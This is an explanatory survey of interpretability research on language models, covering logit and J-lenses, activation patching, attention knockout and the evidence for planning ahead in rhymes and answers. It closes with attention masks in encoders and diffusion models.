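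Removal also shows little when the model would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose a prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and then asks for the capital of France. Deleting the statement might lower the probability of "Paris" only from 0.99 to 0.97, a drop of 0.02 in log-probability, even if the model had taken its answer from the statement. The test shows that the model didn't need the statement, but not whether the model used it.

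Gradients have a different problem. They measure the effect of a tiny change, and if the model is almost certain, a tiny change has almost no effect on the probabilities. Suppose a placeholder is represented by one number $u$, and the model gives "yes" a score of $20u$ and "no" a score of 0. If $p$ is the probability of "yes", then

$$\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial u} = 20 \, (1 - p)$$

At $u = 1$, $1 - p$ is about two billionths, so the gradient is about 0.00000004. The placeholder still decides the answer, since changing $u$ to −1 makes a "no" nearly certain.

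Qwen3-8B is often this confident, leaving less than 1% of the probability to other tokens in one in five outputs. In the most confident fifth of cases, GIF ranked a used placeholder above an unused one 63% to 75% of the time, compared with 84% to 89% for removal and 91% to 96% for Sightline. Removal does better than GIF because it makes a large change, which can flip a confident answer.

Replacing a word avoids some of these problems, though a single replacement may miss the word's influence. The researchers tried several replacement values in the most confident fifth of Qwen3-8B's cases. For 84 used placeholders, the standard replacement left the output unchanged but another value changed it. Removal detected 46% of these placeholders, and Sightline detected 80%.

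### The missing test of the logit lens

None of these studies tests the logit lens. Removal tests need a score for each earlier word, but the lens gives only a list of words for a single cell. To include the lens, researchers would have to invent a score, such as the probability it assigns to words from the placeholder when decoding the cells above the output.

The nearest comparison is the hidden-state probe in the table. Xu and colleagues averaged the residual-stream vectors over the placeholder and over the positions that predict the output, using one middle layer and the last layer. They trained a classifier on the two averages and their elementwise product, with the same labels as Sightline's. The probe scored 9.7 to 16 points below Sightline. At the 1% miss rate, it ruled out only 19% to 24% of the unused placeholders.

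This suggests that the contents of cells predict use less well than attention does, but it doesn't show how a lens would score. The probe can draw on directions that don't show up in a lens because they barely affect the vocabulary scores, and it was trained on thousands of examples of the distinction it had to make. But averaging over positions blurs details that a lens would show cell by cell. A lens might do well when the output copies a distinctive word and badly when a placeholder only determines the format.

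Like the logit lens, a probe shows only that information is readable, not that the model uses it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model a series of numbers whose step sizes repeat (+2, −5 and so on). A probe could decode the relevant step from an earlier position in the series. To test whether the model used that step, they had to copy internal states into a run on a different series. The model then added the copied step to the last number in that series.

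## Both methods tested on the same prompt

A model can complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Zahedi and colleagues looked for these steps in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, using two lenses and an attention trace on the same grid of cells. They then edited single cells to test their readings. The lenses showed "Texas" above both "Dallas" and the last word, "is". Replacing "Texas" with another state above "Dallas" usually changed the answer to that state's capital, while replacing it above "is" almost never did.

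These edits are forms of activation patching, which changes what a cell contains. A related intervention, attention knockout, instead blocks attention between two positions.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output. It has several other names, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among them. As Lincroft and colleagues explain, a basic experiment takes two prompts and three runs:

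1. Run the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and save the cells. The model answers "Sacramento".
2. Run the prompt with "Dallas". The model answers "Austin".
3. Run the "Dallas" prompt again, but at one layer replace the cell above "Dallas" with the saved cell above "Oakland" from the same layer. The remaining layers run as usual.

If the third run gives "Sacramento", the copied cell was enough to redirect the answer in this context. If it still gives "Austin", the answer no longer depended on that cell, perhaps because attention had already moved its information to later positions. Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers and positions. They often record a logit difference, here the score for "Sacramento" minus the score for "Austin", to detect effects too small to change the top word.

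Patching isolates one position at one layer, but it copies everything in that cell. The cell above "Oakland" contains information about the city, the state and whatever else the model has computed by then, so a successful copy doesn't show which of these mattered. To find out, we have to change only part of the cell, which can produce a state the model never reaches by itself.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a cell holds two numbers, and all its natural states lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. If we copy only the first number from (1, 0) into (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from (0, 0), outside the natural range. The shift does no harm if later layers ignore it. But it might activate a pathway that ordinary prompts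 never use, and the experiment would then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often this happens in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. They then trained an algorithm to find edits that would turn "he" into "she" and vice versa. Where the planted pathways drove neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successful edits worked mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one restricted kind of edit at the final token. Low rates are only partly reassuring, because the test often misses pathways made of neurons that each stay within their usual range.

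A whole cell copied from another prompt comes from a real run, so it avoids the problem with (1, 1). It may still be unusual in combination with the other cells of the "Dallas" prompt.

### Attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) introduced attention knockout to find where information travels. To stop position $i$ from reading position $j$, the method extends the causal mask by setting the entry $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity in every head of a layer. In an earlier example, "is" gave 0.80 of its attention to "The", 0.15 to "Dallas" and 0.05 to "capital". Blocking "Dallas" leaves 0.94 for "The" and 0.06 for "capital", so the head loses what "Dallas" supplied and also takes more from the other two words. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax would avoid this second change, but the weights would no longer sum to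 1.

Knockout blocks only the direct route between two positions in the chosen layers. Blocking a single layer often has little effect, because the information may already have moved in an earlier one. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Information can still travel indirectly through a position between the two.

Other components can also compensate for the missing one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. When they disabled all three, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They disabled whole heads by replacing each head's output with an average, but backup components can hide the effect of a blocked attention link in the same way.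 As with removing words from a prompt, a small effect shows only that the model can do without the component.

### What the lenses and the trace showed

Zahedi and colleagues wrote 46 prompts about US cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, with the second set asking for the capital of the city's country. Gemma answered 25 of the US prompts and 30 of the others correctly, and the analysis used only these. Most of the wrong answers gave the intermediate step instead of the final answer, such as "Florida" for Tampa.

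At the city token, the J-lens placed the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7 out of 34, while the logit lens did so only from a median of layer 22. For countries, the medians were layer 15 for the J-lens and layer 24 for the logit lens. As a control, the researchers looked for a state from another prompt, such as California for Dallas, and it never reached either lens's top five at the city token. Looking only at the top word would have missed most of this. On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" was in the J-lens's top five from layer 6, but the top word at the "Dallas" token remained "Dallas" until layer 28.

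"Texas" also appeared at the "is" position, where the J-lens ranked it in the top five from layer 23. "Austin" followed at layer 26. In 92% of the US prompts, the J-lens showed the state at an earlier layer than the capital at this position, as we would expect if the model works in two steps. For cities outside the US, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases, which would fit a memorised link from city to capital.

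The attention trace starts from a chosen cell and works backwards. At each layer, it uses value-weighted attention to divide the attention update among its source positions, then multiplies these shares through the layers, much as rollout does. The paper illustrates the method with a simpler prompt that asks for the capital of Russia. The trace ran from the output down the column above the last token and crossed into the column above "Russia" in the middle layers. It identified the right word and roughly the right depth, but did not show what information the heads had moved between the columns.

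In the Dallas prompt, the causal mask keeps information from moving to earlier tokens, and no token stands between "Dallas" and "is". Any information about Dallas at "is" must therefore have come through direct attention to the "Dallas" column. This doesn't show at which layer the information moved, or in what form.

### Finding the layer of the handoff

To find out when, Zahedi and colleagues copied cells from a run on the "Oakland" prompt, one layer at a time. Copying the cell above the city changed the answer at every layer up to 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on. Copying the cell above "is" changed the answer only from layer 25 on. The researchers call this switch the handoff. After the handoff, the cell above "Dallas" still reads as "Texas" in several layers, but the answer no longer depends on it.

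In the prompt about Russia, the handoff came at a slightly earlier layer. Replacing the cell above "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo" at layers up to 21, but the answer stayed "Moscow" from layer 22 on. This agrees with the depth at which the trace changed columns.

### Swapping one word inside a cell

Copying a cell shows when the city token matters, but it replaces the city along with the state. To change only the state, Zahedi and colleagues used a swap. Each lens assigns a direction to every word, and the swap removes the cell's component along the old word's direction and adds a component along the new word's:

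$$h' = h - (h \cdot d_{\text{old}})\, d_{\text{old}} + s\, |h \cdot d_{\text{old}}|\, d_{\text{new}}$$

Here $h$ is the cell, $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are directions of length 1, and $s$ is the strength. Suppose a cell holds (2, 0.5, 7), "Texas" is the direction (1, 0, 0), and "California" is (0, 1, 0). The cell's component along "Texas" is 2. A swap with strength 4 removes it and adds 4 × 2 = 8 along "California", so the cell becomes (0, 8.5, 7). The third number, which might represent anything else about the city, stays the same.

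With strength 4, this edit redirected the answer in 92% of 40 pairs of US prompts when the researchers applied it above the city at layer 21. The table gives the share of pairs in which each edit produced the new capital:

| Edit | US cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| State or country swapped above the city, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| State or country swapped above the city, logit lens directions | 38% | 25% |
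| City name swapped above the city | 65% | 85% |
| Random change above the city | 0% | 0% |
| State or country swapped above the last word, J-lens directions | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The random changes show that not just any disturbance of the cell would work. Swapping the state also worked more often than swapping the city, which suggests that the later layers use the state held above "Dallas" rather than the city's name. A strength of 4 adds more of "California" than there was of "Texas", which could give the cell unnatural values. Copying the whole cell from the "Oakland" run avoids this exaggeration and succeeded about as often.

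A successful swap shows that changing the country above the city is enough to change the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model normally takes two steps. For cities outside the US, the swap worked 98% of the time, even though the lens readings suggested a memorised shortcut. The model may have more than one way to reach a capital.

### Readable in two places, used in one

The swap above "is" almost never produced the new capital, even though both lenses could read the state there. On the Dallas prompt, it made the model answer "California", naming the state instead of its capital. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the copy of "Texas" above "Dallas" and doesn't use the copy above "is".

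This is probably right, though a failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the swap may have used the wrong direction. In another experiment, the researchers tried to change the answers to prompts that ask for antonyms or French translations. J-lens swaps succeeded at most 1% of the time, but copying the whole cell worked in 80% to 88% of cases, so the information was in the cell and the lens's directions missed it. The researchers found that J-lens swaps tend to fail where the lens can't read the word at its own token. The lens can read "Texas" above "is", so a wrong direction seems less likely to explain the failed swap there.

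The two lenses' directions also suit different interventions. In prompts that ask for a country's capital, Zahedi and colleagues tried to change the answer directly by adding a capital's direction to the last cell. This worked for at least 90% of prompts from layer 7 with logit lens directions, but only from layer 28 with J-lens directions. When they instead swapped the country at its own token, J-lens directions succeeded for 73% of pairs at layer 20, compared with 2% for logit lens directions. A logit lens direction represents a word that the position is about to output, while a J-lens direction represents what later layers tend to turn into that word. The two directions for a word become more alike in later layers, so a late swap above "is" may mainly make the model output "California" directly.

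### Limits of the experiment

The two-hop results come from one model and one form of prompt, with single-token words and only questions that the model answered correctly. With 40 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 92% result is 82% to 100%. In a pilot on a smaller Gemma model, J-lens swaps also beat logit lens swaps, 90% to 23%, but the pilot used the simpler questions about countries and capitals.

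The attention trace ignores the feed-forward blocks, and Zahedi and colleagues describe it as "a guide to where to edit, not proof". The trace could follow "Texas" from one column to another, but it could not show a feed-forward block turning "Texas" into "Austin", which may well be how that step happens.

### Attention knockout and factual recall

Before MicroLens, researchers had combined vocabulary readouts with interventions on attention. Geva and colleagues studied sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They used about 1,200 sentences that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J.

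They blocked the last position from reading the subject and measured the effect, rather than starting from the attention patterns. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. This suggested that the last position first takes in the relation ("is owned by") and then reads from the subject.

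In an upper layer of GPT-2, the top words in a vocabulary readout at the last token of "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Across the test sentences, close to half of the top 50 words at the subject's last token appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Disabling early feed-forward blocks reduced that share by about 88%, while disabling attention reduced it by less than 30%, so the feed-forward blocks seemed to supply most of these associations.

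Decoding the attention updates at the last position connected the two findings. For 68% of the sentences, at least one layer's attention update had the model's answer as its top word. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30%. Yet in the subject's cell, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. The heads extracted one association among many, and a lens reading of the subject's cell would hardly have revealed which one.

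The roles of attention and feed-forward blocks may differ in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, attention in early layers contributes more to recalling facts at the subject's last token than the feed-forward blocks do.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary". They traced the computation backwards with path patching, a version of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. The three heads described above, which they named Name Movers, stood out for their large positive effect on the answer.

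At the last position, the heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copied the name. To check this, the researchers multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding. The more attention a head gave a name, the more it raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. But two other heads attended to names in the same way and lowered their scores, so the researchers could not have told the two groups apart from attention patterns alone.

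Wang and colleagues also used intervention to find out why the Name Movers attended more to "Mary" than to "John". Four earlier heads, which they called S-Inhibition heads, attended from the last position to the second "John". Patching these heads' effect on the Name Movers' queries made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The full circuit has 26 heads and reproduces 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But the researchers also searched for the worst case and found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The gap reached 87% of the original preference, so the circuit leaves out parts that the model can use.

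Effects measured one head at a time may also change when another head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this by changing an S-Inhibition head and remeasuring the effect of replacing a Name Mover's output. That effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Because they fixed the Name Mover's output, the test leaves out the shift in attention that S-Inhibition heads normally cause. They call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads remained unresolved.

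### A fact against a false statement

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small repeated the false answer in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

At the last position, the important heads all attended strongly to the earlier "Google", whether they favoured "Apple" or "Google", so their attention patterns did not distinguish them. Decoding their outputs showed that the two heads that most favoured "Apple" barely promoted it and instead lowered the score of "Google".

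This led to the prediction that making these heads attend more to "Google" would make the model say "Apple" more often, which seems odd if we look only at attention. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two attention weights by five, and the share of false answers fell from 96% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three weights lowered the share from 70% to 50%.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results on both models. They also found that GPT-2 small knew the correct answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts, although the dataset was supposed to contain only facts it knew. In Llama 3.1 8B, the computation was spread over more heads. The intervention's effect also depended on the wording of the prompt, and it was ineffective for topics that were rare in the original data. As they write it, the intervention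 multiplies the attention weight itself, so a weight of 0.4 would become 2. A softmax never produces a weight above 1, so here too the model can't reach the edited state by itself.

### Decoding what each token writes

The work on Name Movers and on false statements decoded the output of whole heads. A finer method decodes the part of the output that came from each position. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, calculate how much position $j$ adds to the score of a word $w$ through attention in layer $l$:

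$$\Delta^l_{w \leftarrow j} = \Big( \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\, v^h_j\, W^h_O \Big) \cdot u_w$$

The sum in brackets is the total that the layer's heads bring from $j$ to the reading position $i$, and $u_w$ is the unembedding column for $w$. The result combines the attention weight, the value and the vocabulary readout in one number. Subtracting the result for a second word shows why the model scored one word above the other, such as "has" above "have".

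Because a column soon mixes several words, the full method, ALTI-Logit, divides each column's contribution among the input tokens. Suppose that after "Once upon a", the columns above "upon" and "a" add 10 and 4 to the score of "time". If "upon" makes up half of the first column's content and a quarter of the second's, its share is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The method estimates these proportions by multiplying contributions through the layers, as rollout does, but it bases them on the vectors that the heads bring in, not just on the attention weights.

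Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on sentences in which grammar determines the next word. It ranked the decisive word, such as the subject a verb must agree with, higher than gradients or removing words did. They also used the direct, single-layer scores to match words between German sentences and their English translations. Measured against alignments marked by people, these scores had an error of 26.0%, compared with 48.6% for attention weights. Both tests compare the scores with what people consider the right source. A model might reach the correct answer using a different word, and an accurate explanation would then score poorly.

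The score for a token includes only what reaches the output through attention. Feed-forward blocks have a separate score that the method doesn't divide among the tokens. Suppose that attention moves "Texas" from "Dallas" to "is" and a feed-forward block there raises the score of "Austin". ALTI-Logit would assign that increase to the block, and "Dallas" might receive almost nothing. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so in the sentence about Mary and John, the score for the second "John" leaves out its main effect on the answer, which is to change where the Name Movers attend. Ferrando and colleagues recommend the method as a debugging tool to use alongside others.

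The *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) offers a similar combination in a viewer. It starts from a prediction and works backwards, keeping only the links whose estimated contribution exceeds a threshold. Clicking a link shows which heads were responsible, with maps of their attention weights and contributions side by side. Clicking a cell shows its logit lens reading and the words that the last update promoted or suppressed. The viewer can do the same for a single head or feed-forward neuron. In one example, a sentence describes a war that began in 1732, and a feed-forward block in the small model OPT-125m promotes numbers above 32 for the year it ended.

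According to Tufanov and colleagues, this is about 100 times faster than typical patching methods, because the tool estimates contributions from a single run. For the same reason, it can't detect backup heads, which become active only when something else fails. The threshold may also hide many small contributions that matter together. On the Dallas prompt, such a tool could show attention bringing "Texas" to "is", but we would still need to edit the cell there to learn that the model doesn't use that "Texas" to produce "Austin".

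## Earlier positions that anticipate later tokens

A lens can show a word at a position before that word appears in the text. In a model with a causal mask, this is a correct prediction, because later tokens cannot influence earlier positions. Speech provides a clear case, since the later words have not yet reached the model. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to PersonaPlex, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. A user asked it to compare renewable energy sources and "explain their pros and cons". After "their", the lens decoded "own" and "pro" from intermediate layers, and after "and" it decoded "con". After "explain", it decoded "why" and "how" instead of "their", so some predictions were wrong.

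### The replacement test

We can tell a prediction from backward influence by replacing the later token and running the model again, as in the earlier tests. Suppose the lens shows "fish" at "to" in "They met at the bank to fish". If it still shows "fish" there when we change the last word to "borrow", the model must have predicted "fish" from the earlier tokens and its training.

If the model generated the later word, we have to force the replacement. Changing the prompt until the model produces another word is a different experiment, because a new prompt can alter both the earlier reading and the later word. We can also test this with random sampling. The same prompt may lead to "fish" in one run and "borrow" in the next, but the cells above the prompt are the same in both.

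The replacement test doesn't show whether the earlier prediction helped the model write the later word. To find out, we have to edit the earlier cell.

### Decoding several tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) examined how much a single cell reveals about tokens beyond the next one. GPT-J, the model they used, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The final state above "in" has to predict "New", and they tested whether a cell at that position also contains "York".

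Future Lens tests two ways to predict later tokens from a single hidden state. One trains a linear map from the hidden state to the model's later prediction. The other copies the hidden state into a run on an unrelated prompt and checks whether the model continues as it did in the original run. The second approach worked best when ten trained vectors replaced the words of the unrelated prompt. It then recovered the token after next with more than 48% accuracy on 1,000 test positions, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that uses only how often tokens follow one another.

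Accuracy for this token peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the immediate next token peaked in the last layer. The 48% probably overstates how much information about later tokens a typical cell contains, because Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and the second run received "New" before it had to produce "York". The linear maps had no such help and beat the baseline by much less.

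In ordinary text, the information a position carries about later tokens fades within a few tokens. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on three recent models and found that the probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than guessing from word frequencies. The range depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on an artificial grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded much more about later steps.

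### Planning a rhyme

A model writing a rhyme can benefit from anticipating tokens further ahead. In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) and *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) both describe the experiment and test how far it generalises.

Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a separately trained network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to split Haiku's internal states into features. At the line break, before Haiku wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. The same state could therefore come before either ending, so the ending can't have determined it.

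When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They then suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green", trying one position at a time. The intervention affected the final word only when they applied it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

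Similar information exists at the line break in other models, but few seem to use it there. Ma and Rui found that probes could decode the coming rhyme word from this position in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. They then replaced the state at the line break with the one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the output to the new rhyme family in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer, while replacing the state at the last word of the first line worked throughout. In those two models, the line break may contain the rhyme simply because it attends to the word before it.

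Jacopin ran a similar test on small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Copying the entire state at the line break at every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copy. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not as a refutation.

Maar and colleagues conclude more broadly that models with one billion or more parameters plan rhymes. They took the average difference between a model's internal states on lines with one rhyme and on lines with another, and added it at a single position. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models they tested. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

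Changing the state above the last word gives weaker evidence of planning because that state has to represent the word's own sound, so editing it resembles replacing the word in the prompt. Better evidence comes from the middle of the second line. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma2 9B towards "-ight", "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the final word of each couplet and had the model complete what was left. It produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words it had written already led towards the rhyme. The model could have done this without having selected the exact final word in advance.

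### Answers before written reasoning

Chat models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Zahedi and colleagues used lenses to check whether Gemma-3-4B-it had the answer before it began writing. For example, they asked for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands and told the model to think step by step. At the question mark, before the model had written "Australia", "Canberra" became the J-lens's top word at layer 25 of 34 and the logit lens's top word at layer 27.

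They repeated this with 400 questions, 100 each of four kinds, and kept the 258 that the model answered correctly. Retrieval questions ask for one fact, and multi-hop questions combine two. Serial questions involve several steps of deduction or tracking changes, and ordering puzzles ask the model to put objects in order using clues. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first in any cell before the first word of the reasoning.

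With so many cells to search, a plausible word might rank first in one of them by chance. So the researchers ran the same search for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "Lisbon" when the answer was "Madrid". If a question had several wrong answers, they used the one the lens ranked highest.

| Kind of question | Correct answers | Readable early, logit lens | Readable early, J-lens | Wrong answer ranked first |
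|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16% to 20% |

In the ordering puzzles, the lenses ranked a wrong answer first more often than the right one, so the model probably worked out the order while writing its reasoning. For the other kinds, the large gap between right and wrong answers suggests that the model had often settled on an answer, or at least favoured one, before it wrote any steps. But Zahedi and colleagues didn't edit the cells in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the model used the early answer or worked it out again in the written steps.

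### How training links later tokens to earlier states

During training, later tokens affect how a model computes earlier states. Suppose a training text contains "They met at the bank to fish". At "to", the model should predict "fish", and it may do so partly by reading the state at "bank". If the prediction is poor, training adjusts the weights used to compute that state, so the model will compute a slightly different one the next time it processes "bank".

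Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, express this by treating the weights $\theta$ as if each position had its own copy, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss for the prediction at position $j$, the gradient that training follows is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ show how the computation at position $i$ should change to improve a later prediction. For example, suppose the state at position 1 is $h = 2w$, and position 2 uses $h$ as its prediction of a number. If $w = 1$ and the correct number is 6, the squared error is $(6 - 2)^2 = 16$ and its gradient with respect to $w$ is −16. A training step of size 0.05 raises $w$ to 1.8 and $h$ to 3.6, so the later number has changed how the model computes the earlier state. After training, $w$ is fixed, so replacing the 6 with a 10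 does not change $h$.

A cell above "bank" may look river-like partly because of a "fish" in the training data, but not because of the "fish" at the end of the current prompt.

### Two explanations of apparent planning

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an earlier state might help with later predictions. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later position, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under *breadcrumbs*, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and the result also happens to be useful later.

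To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models without the gradient terms where $j > i$. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but training doesn't reward those positions for preparing information for later ones. If it does much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter.

The first experiment used a task that calls for pre-caching. Each position receives a random number $x$. The target is sometimes the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise the current $x$. Computing each sine as its number arrives helps predict later targets, although the current position doesn't need it. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this, with a scaled loss between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic ones had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

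On natural text the difference was much smaller. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. In experiments with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching was more important in larger models.

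In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. The gap may be larger partly because they also stopped later losses from training the matrices that produce the keys and values of earlier positions, which Wu and colleagues allowed. Blocking this makes it harder for a model to learn what to read.

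Rofin and colleagues point out a third way for a state to contain information that isn't needed yet. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position may also appear at others where it has no immediate use.

Rofin and colleagues then examined features in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they compared its effect on later predictions with its effect on the next token, and measured how much a linear map that predicts up to five tokens ahead relied on it. The map relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions, which they consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs. This result concerns ordinary text over short distances, so it may not apply to poems. The two explanations are also hard to separate in a poem, because a "rabbit" feature at the line break prepares for the rhyme but may also help the model choose the first word of the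 line.

### Comparing the methods on anticipation

A lens can show anticipation directly, and the J-lens is better suited to this than the logit lens. At the line break in the carrot poem, the logit lens would tend to favour the next word, "His", while the J-lens could also show a later word, such as "rabbit". The J-lens also gives better readings in the middle layers, where Pal and colleagues found the most information about later tokens.

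In Zahedi and colleagues' test, however, the answers typically appeared only one or two layers earlier with the J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports that its main results held when the lens counted only effects on the current position. Much of the J-lens's advantage may therefore come from translating between the coordinates of different layers. Because the J-lens averages over later positions, it can't show when or whether the model will write a word.

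Once the model has written the later token, an attention pattern can show whether the positions that led to that token read from the anticipating cell, but it can't show the anticipation itself. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that attended to the end of the first line from every position in the second line. They steered the model at the line break, then copied only these two heads' steered outputs into an ordinary run. In four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations.

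Attention patterns can also suggest how the earlier position obtained its information. Ma and Rui ranked heads in Gemma-3-27B by how strongly the line break attended to the rhyme word before it. Each of the top three heads gave that word at least 95% of its attention, but replacing their outputs with those from a poem with another rhyme had almost no effect. Replacing the outputs of the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. The attention weights helped identify which heads to test, but only the intervention showed how many the model needed. In Maar and colleagues' experiment, the two heads attended in much the same way throughout the second line but affected the next word only at certain positions, usually near the end.

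## Models in which later tokens do change earlier positions

Several kinds of model have no causal mask or only a partial one, so in "They met at the bank to fish", "fish" can change the cells above "bank". In most of these models, only some positions can attend to later ones.

### Which positions can read later ones

Encoders such as BERT have no causal mask, so every position attends to every other position in every layer. Engineers also turn left-to-right models into encoders by removing the mask and training them further, usually to represent whole texts as vectors for search. *Causal2Vec* (2025) reports that many models don't benefit from this because they learned to process text with the mask in place.

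A prefix mask allows two-way attention only within the prompt. If the whole sentence is in the prompt, "bank" can attend to "fish", but the model still writes its answer from left to right. Access to later tokens doesn't always improve results. *Project Ariadne* (2026) compared prefix and causal masks in a model that plans how to synthesise molecules. With one kind of prompt, theprefix model had the known route among its top ten suggestions for 29.4% of molecules, compared with 42.5% for the causal model.

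Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once over repeated passes. *Bifocal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares three attention masks for these models. With full two-way attention, even the prompt's keys and values depend on the unfinished output, so the software has to recompute them on every pass. With a causal mask, the software can store the prompt's keys and values, but no position can attend to later positions. Block-wise attention is two-way inside a block and left-to-right between blocks.

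*PreDiff-LM* (2026) treats the prompt and the output differently. If $B_{ij} = 1$ means that position $i$ may read position $j$, its mask is

$$B_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & i \text{ in the output} \\ 1 & i, j \text{ in the prompt and } j \le i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Output positions attend to all positions, while prompt positions attend only to the prompt up to that point. The paper uses causal attention for the prompt because the model starts from the weights of a left-to-right model.

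DiffusionGemma combines a causal prompt with two-way attention in blocks of 256 tokens. According to Google's developer guide, the model processes each finished block once more with causal attention and stores the resulting keys and values. So while the model is revising a block, the cells above "bank" can depend on "fish", but later blocks use keys and values for "bank" that the model computed without "fish".

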